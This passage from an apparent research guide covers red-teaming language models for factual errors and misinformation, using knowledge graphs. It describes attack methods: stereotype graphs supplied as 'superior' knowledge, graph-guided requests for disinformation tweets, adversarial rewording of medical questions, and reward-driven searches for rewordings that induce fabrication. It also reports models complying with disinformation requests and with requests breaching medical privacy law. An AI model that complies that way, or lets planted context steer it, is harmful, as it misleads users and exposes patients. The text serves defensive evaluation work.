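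This screen can catch a false claim even if the model repeats it consistently. But it can confirm only relations that the graph contains, so it might flag a new but true medical finding as misinformation. A smaller share of its flags would be correct in ordinary use if harmful statements were rarer there than in the test. The graph also needs protection, because an attacker who can edit both the graph and the training data could make them agree.

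### Graphs of stereotypes and false narratives

Red teams also use graphs of false or harmful claims to create test prompts, then check whether the model repeats the claims or builds on them. These tests don't apply relation rules.

*Red-Teaming for Uncovering Societal Bias in Large Language Models* (Luo, Ghawanmeh and colleagues, 2025) describes BiasKG, a knowledge graph of stereotypes. GPT-4 turned 25,602 entries from an existing collection of stereotypes into 51,371 triples. For each test question, a program retrieves the most relevant triples and gives them to the model with an instruction to treat them as a superior source of knowledge. On one set of questions about social groups, this raised GPT-4o's rate of biased answers from 9.0% to 18.7%, but Mistral 7B's rate barely changed, from 27.2% to 26.9%.

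A second test asked models whether they agreed with stereotypes. When the prompt also asked for an explanation, GPT-4o's share of biased answers rose from 0.4% to 27.9%. When it asked for no explanation, the share fell from 0.9% to zero. All the models are now old. The prompts also told them to answer from the supplied stereotypes rather than their own knowledge, so a biased answer may reflect instruction-following as much as prejudice.

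Cuevas, Dash and colleagues (2025) used graphs in *Anecdoctoring* to test whether models would write disinformation. They collected 9,815 fact-checking articles from the United States and India, in English, Spanish and Hindi, and grouped them into 501 false narratives. GPT-4o extracted a graph of the people, places and events in each narrative, and an attacking model used the graph to write a request for a misleading tweet. Several of the four tested models complied more than 80% of the time in every language and country.

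Using groups of related claims instead of single ones raised the success rate by 14% on average, and adding the graphs raised it by another 9%. Cuevas and colleagues don't consider the graphs' effect on success rates substantial. They think the graphs mainly help with interpretability, since a red team can use a graph to see whom a false narrative targets in a particular country.

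## Judging whether a finding is a real vulnerability

A contradiction that survives the checks for false alarms shows that the model has given a wrong answer. To call it a vulnerability, the tester has to show four more things:

- An adversary can reach the failure in the product that people use.
- The failure repeats across fresh attempts and different wordings.
- The wrong answer would affect somebody's decision.
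- The adversary would gain from it.

The same tests apply to a correct answer that misleading context can change.

### Applying the four tests

Testers often question a model directly, while the public uses it through an app that can search the web. Search can remove a failure or create one. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) covers an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which web access made chatbots more accurate on some prompts but also amplified misinformation. The tester should repeat each question in the deployed product, with search on and, where possible, off. If the failure appears only with search on, the cited pages may show where the false claim came from.

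NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) tested six chatbots with web access on 30 questions about false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. State-aligned websites appeared more often in the answers of Anthropic's Claude when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. NPR also cites work by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. An adversary would probably do best by targeting a fact that many people rely on but few reliable pages cover.

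A failure doesn't have to happen every time to pass the repetition test. If a false web page misleads a chatbot in 5% of its answers and 100,000 people ask the question, about 5,000 of them get the wrong answer. The tester should report the share of attempts that failed and spread the attempts over several days, because answers can change from day to day. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and annotated the replies to 22 of the questions. Many answers were reliable, but a handful were clearly inconsistent.

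To count as a real vulnerability, a failure has to appear under ordinary wordings if the victim types the question, but one wording that triggers it is enough if the adversary does.

An adversary can benefit from a failure even if it appears only in their own chat. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* describes ideological actors who ask leading questions and then cite the chatbot's answer to make a false claim look credible. Others try to influence the answers that everyone gets. NewsGuard reports that the pro-Kremlin Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims.

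### Two illustrations

In one hypothetical finding, a model affirms that the village of Kinawley is in County Fermanagh, that Fermanagh is in Northern Ireland and that Northern Ireland is in the United Kingdom, but denies that Kinawley is in the United Kingdom. In another, a model lists the herbal remedy St John's wort among the products that interact with the blood thinner warfarin, but when asked about St John's wort, it answers that the remedy doesn't interact with warfarin. The relation "interacts with" is symmetric, so one of these two answers must be false. The denial is the dangerous one because St John's wort can weaken warfarin's effect.

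| Test | Village | Drug interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Can an adversary reach it? | No. With web search on, the model finds the right answer. | Yes. A seller's web pages make the false answer more common when search is on. |
| Does it repeat? | In 9 of 10 attempts with search off | In 4 of 10 attempts with search on, across three ordinary wordings |
| Does it affect a decision? | Rarely | Yes. A patient might take both products. |
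| Does the adversary gain? | Not obviously | Yes. The seller sells more of the remedy. |

The drug finding is a vulnerability, even though it repeats less often than the village finding. The village finding is an error that the developer may want to fix, but a red team shouldn't put it at the top of a report.

The verdict could change with the application. Suppose a shipping company used the model, without web search, to decide which customs rules apply to addresses near the Irish border. The model's answer about the village's location would then affect real decisions, and a smuggler might gain from a wrong answer.

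A finding can also be serious without an adversary. Even if no seller could influence the answer about St John's wort, it could still harm patients who asked an innocent question. A red team should report this as a safety defect, and it may be more urgent than many vulnerabilities. According to BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026), researchers rated half of the answers that five chatbots gave to evidence-based medical questions as somewhat or highly problematic.

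### What testers find without a graph

A tester who mainly wants harmful failures could skip the graph and attack questions that already matter. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, did this with models including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. They took 100 multiple-choice medical exam questions from the MedQA dataset that each model had answered correctly. An attacking model then altered each question for up to five rounds, reading the earlier replies before choosing the next change. Its six tools included asking which treatment is *not* suitable, adding a distracting story, and inserting a physiologically impossible detail.

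The attacks overturned 94% of the correct answers for the median model and 69% for the most robust, o4-mini. In a second test, the researchers used 192 open-ended health cases and the six models that had done best on them. They designed each attack to make a model break a specific guideline it had initially followed, such as referring the patient to an emergency department. These attacks succeeded 76% of the time on average.

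The MedQA figure partly reflects the number of tries. If a model had an independent 10% chance of error in each of five rounds, the attacks would overturn 41% of its answers. But to reach 94%, it would need an error rate of about 43% per round, so repeated tries alone probably don't explain the figure. A bigger problem is that some tools change the question. Inverting the question was the most effective tool, with an average success rate of 60%, but an inverted question has a different right answer. A model that gets it wrong may still have the original fact but handle negation badly, which a tester could also discover with the negation rule.

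Pan and colleagues also found failures that a graph of facts would never reveal. They wrote 81 scenarios in which doing what the user asked would breach medical privacy law, and the models complied with direct requests in 86% of cases on average. This compliance is harmful even if no two answers contradict each other.

Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, attacked only the wording. They tested five open and five closed models on three datasets, and each model answered from documents supplied in the prompt. The documents stayed the same while a program searched for a rewording of the question that would make the model depart from them. One of the methods used a model to propose rewordings and gave each a reward of

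R = S_hall − λ(1 − S_eq)

S_hall is how many of five signs of fabrication a judge model found in the reply. S_eq is 1 if a second judge decided the new question meant the same as the original, and 0 otherwise. Because λ is large, a rewording that changes the meaning scores badly no matter how much fabrication it causes.

The attacks reduced the models' faithfulness to the documents by up to 50% (for GPT-5-mini). This is a worst case found by searching, so it doesn't show how often ordinary users would get an unfaithful answer. Two of the methods also steered models towards the reply "Unable to answer". That is a failure if the documents contain the answer, but it misleads people much less than a false statement.

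None of the studies described so far compares graph-guided and graph-free probing by the harm found per query. Cuevas and colleagues come closest, but they measured how often models complied with requests for disinformation, and their graphs had no relation rules. The published numbers from separate studies can't be compared, because Pan and colleagues count overturned exam answers while KonTest counts broken rules.

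A fair comparison would test both methods on the same model and subject, with the same number of queries, including those used on neighbour facts and failed attacks. Experts who didn't know which method had found each failure would then score its potential harm and count variations of the same failure as one. Until someone runs such a comparison, a red team has no good evidence for putting its whole budget into either method.

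### False claims already in circulation

Fact checkers base their questions on false claims that people are already sharing. In an analysis dated 28 August, Full Fact (2026) reports asking chatbots about fake content and false claims online, before and after publishing articles about them. The subjects included AI-generated images, wars and royal quarrels. Several models gave misinformation even after the articles appeared.

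These failures matter to users, because people ask a chatbot about a shocking image when they're deciding whether to believe or share it. The failures don't show how often chatbots fail in general, because Full Fact based its questions on false claims already circulating, and such questions are probably harder than average.

NPR's results are more favourable. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and the researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading one about each. For instance, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. The researchers asked several chatbots why Ukraine had bombed it, and all of them rejected the premise. Across all the questions, chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time, and they left it unchallenged less often than the first page of search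 results did. Search engines' AI summaries did worse than the search results.

Some of the remaining answers were partly right. Meta AI attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and raised doubts only in the sixth paragraph. A tester judging whether an answer would affect a decision should consider what a user would take from the opening lines.

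A graph of settled facts could miss most of these failures. Wikidata may have an entry for the monastery, but it is unlikely to record promptly that a claim about its shelling is false. As with obscure facts, a missing triple doesn't show whether the claim is true. Relation rules don't help much either, because a fabricated story can be consistent. A red team therefore needs people who can establish what happened, and their work may also help correct the failures. In Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, researchers tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Built-in web search wasn't enough to make the models reliable, but evidence that people had selected improved their performance.

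### Other blind spots

Chatbots can get recent events wrong even when nobody is spreading a rumour. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a Forum AI study of four chatbots' answers to more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. In Full Fact's daily tests, chatbots also presented outdated information as current, and rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A graph can catch some of these errors if its triples include dates and places and somebody keeps them up to date.

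Opinions and emphasis have no reference answer to check them against. NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive replies about China's government when the researchers asked in Chinese instead of English. Every statement in such replies could be true.

Harmful instructions are a different kind of failure, because a correct answer can be dangerous. Graphs can still help organise tests for them. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) link harmful questions with similar meanings and turn paths through the resulting graph into conversations. The links keep each conversation coherent but don't imply that any two answers must agree.

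Tool use needs tests of actions. A model that correctly answers every question about an airline's refund rules may still cancel the wrong booking.

### What a report may claim

A list of failures shows that each one happened. To say anything about how often the model fails, the tester needs a random sample from a clearly defined set of questions. Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2024), in *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*, show how to obtain formal bounds from a knowledge graph. They originally called their method QuaCer-C and later LLMCert-C. It works as follows:

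1. Choose a starting entity, such as "paracetamol overdose" in PrimeKG, a medical graph.
2. Pick a random path from that entity. In the main description of the path sampling, the program first chooses the length, up to five, so that short paths don't dominate.
3. Turn the path into a multiple-choice question, using randomly chosen names for the entities and relations. Add passages about the entities on the path, so that the model can work out the answer from the prompt.
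4. In the harder version, shuffle the passages and add distractors, which are passages about entities that would lead the model down a wrong path.
5. Repeat this 250 times and count the correct answers.
6. Calculate a 95% confidence interval for the probability of a correct answer.

The last step uses the Clopper–Pearson method to bound p, the probability that the model answers a question correctly. If the model gets k of n questions right, the lower bound is the value of p that gives a 2.5% chance of k or more correct answers. The upper bound is the value that gives a 2.5% chance of k or fewer. The method doesn't require access to the model's weights. The table shows the average bounds for four of the tested models, all of which are now old.

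| Model | Wikidata, plain | Wikidata, with distractors | PrimeKG, plain | PrimeKG, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80–89% | 64–75% | 97–100% | 92–98% |
| GPT-4o | 80–89% | 62–74% | 97–100% | 85–95% |
| Phi-3 (14B) | 54–66% | 33–45% | 93–98% | 75–85% |
| Llama (11B) | 50–63% | 33–45% | 91–97% | 84–92% |

Each certificate holds only for its own starting entity and its own way of generating questions. Adding distractors lowered GPT-4o's bounds on the same Wikidata graph by 15 to 18 percentage points. The researchers chose starting entities from well-connected parts of the graph, so the results don't cover obscure ones. Because the passages supply the facts, the method measures how well a model reads, as reflected in the published title, *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (2026). A tester who wants bounds on what the model has learned can leave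 out the passages and use the same calculation.

The bounds are also weaker than the word "certificate" suggests. If a model gets all 250 questions right, the lower bound is

0.025^(1/250) ≈ 98.5%

The true error rate could therefore still be 1.5%, or 15,000 failures in a graph that yields a million questions. To lower the upper bound to 0.1%, the model would have to answer about 3,700 questions without a mistake. The bound also describes an average over random questions, while an adversary looks for the worst one. Pan and colleagues' models had a median score above 80% on MedQA, but the attacks then overturned most of their correct answers.

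*Lumos* (Chaudhary and colleagues) stresses that these intervals are valid only if the tester draws every question independently from the same distribution. An adaptive search breaks this condition, so the tester has to compute the interval from only the questions drawn at random.

A sound claim might look like this: "On 1 December 2026, this version of the model, with web search off, gave wrong answers to 12 of 300 questions. We drew the questions at random from the drug interactions in version 3 of our graph. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 2% to 7%." The report should also include the language, the prompt templates and the number of refusals, because each can change the result. The interval accounts only for sampling error. If 3% of the graph's triples are wrong, most of those 12 errors could be false alarms.

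For each vulnerability, the report should give the exact prompts and replies, the number of failed attempts, and what the adversary needs to control. It should also state which of the four tests the team checked and which it only assumed were met. A red team can usually measure repetition but often has to estimate gain.

### Retesting after a repair

Developers can make a reported failure disappear without fixing its cause. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing no longer produced an AI summary for them. Google told NPR that it had updated some of its responses too. Removing the summaries protects anyone who types those queries, but it doesn't show what would happen with a related question.

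Publishing a finding can have the same effect, because a chatbot with web search may find the report and copy the right answer from it, even if nobody has changed the model.

A tester can use neighbour facts to tell a patch from a real fix. Before reporting, the tester randomly splits the related facts into two groups, discloses one to the developer and withholds the other. For St John's wort, the disclosed group might include its interaction with warfarin, while the withheld group has its interactions with other drugs, each in both directions. After the repair, the tester asks the model about both groups.

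Suppose the model originally failed on 12 of 20 disclosed facts and 24 of 40 held-out ones, 60% of each. If it now fails on none of the disclosed facts but still fails on 22 of the held-out ones, the developer has patched only the test items. If it fails on only 4 of the held-out facts, the repair has probably spread beyond the test items. This check is necessary because, in the earlier result from Lin and colleagues, training a model on the coordinates of US states greatly improved its answers about those coordinates but barely reduced its contradictions when it compared states.

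The retest should also include new wordings of the disclosed questions and some facts the model got right before the repair, in case it now gets them wrong. If the failure was a manipulable answer, the tester should also try new kinds of misleading context. Pan and colleagues warn that developers could tune their models to resist the particular attacks in their toolbox. After a repair such as structure-aware training, the tester should check that the model still accepts correct context. The tester should count refusals separately, since a model that declines every question about herbal remedies would pass the retest without having learned anything.

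The developer may be able to see every question in its logs, so held-out questions that the tester asks before the repair may not stay secret. If the old version remains available, the tester can avoid this by waiting until the repair is finished and then asking both versions the held-out questions. Once the developer has seen the results, the tester needs new questions for the next round and can generate them from the graph with little effort.
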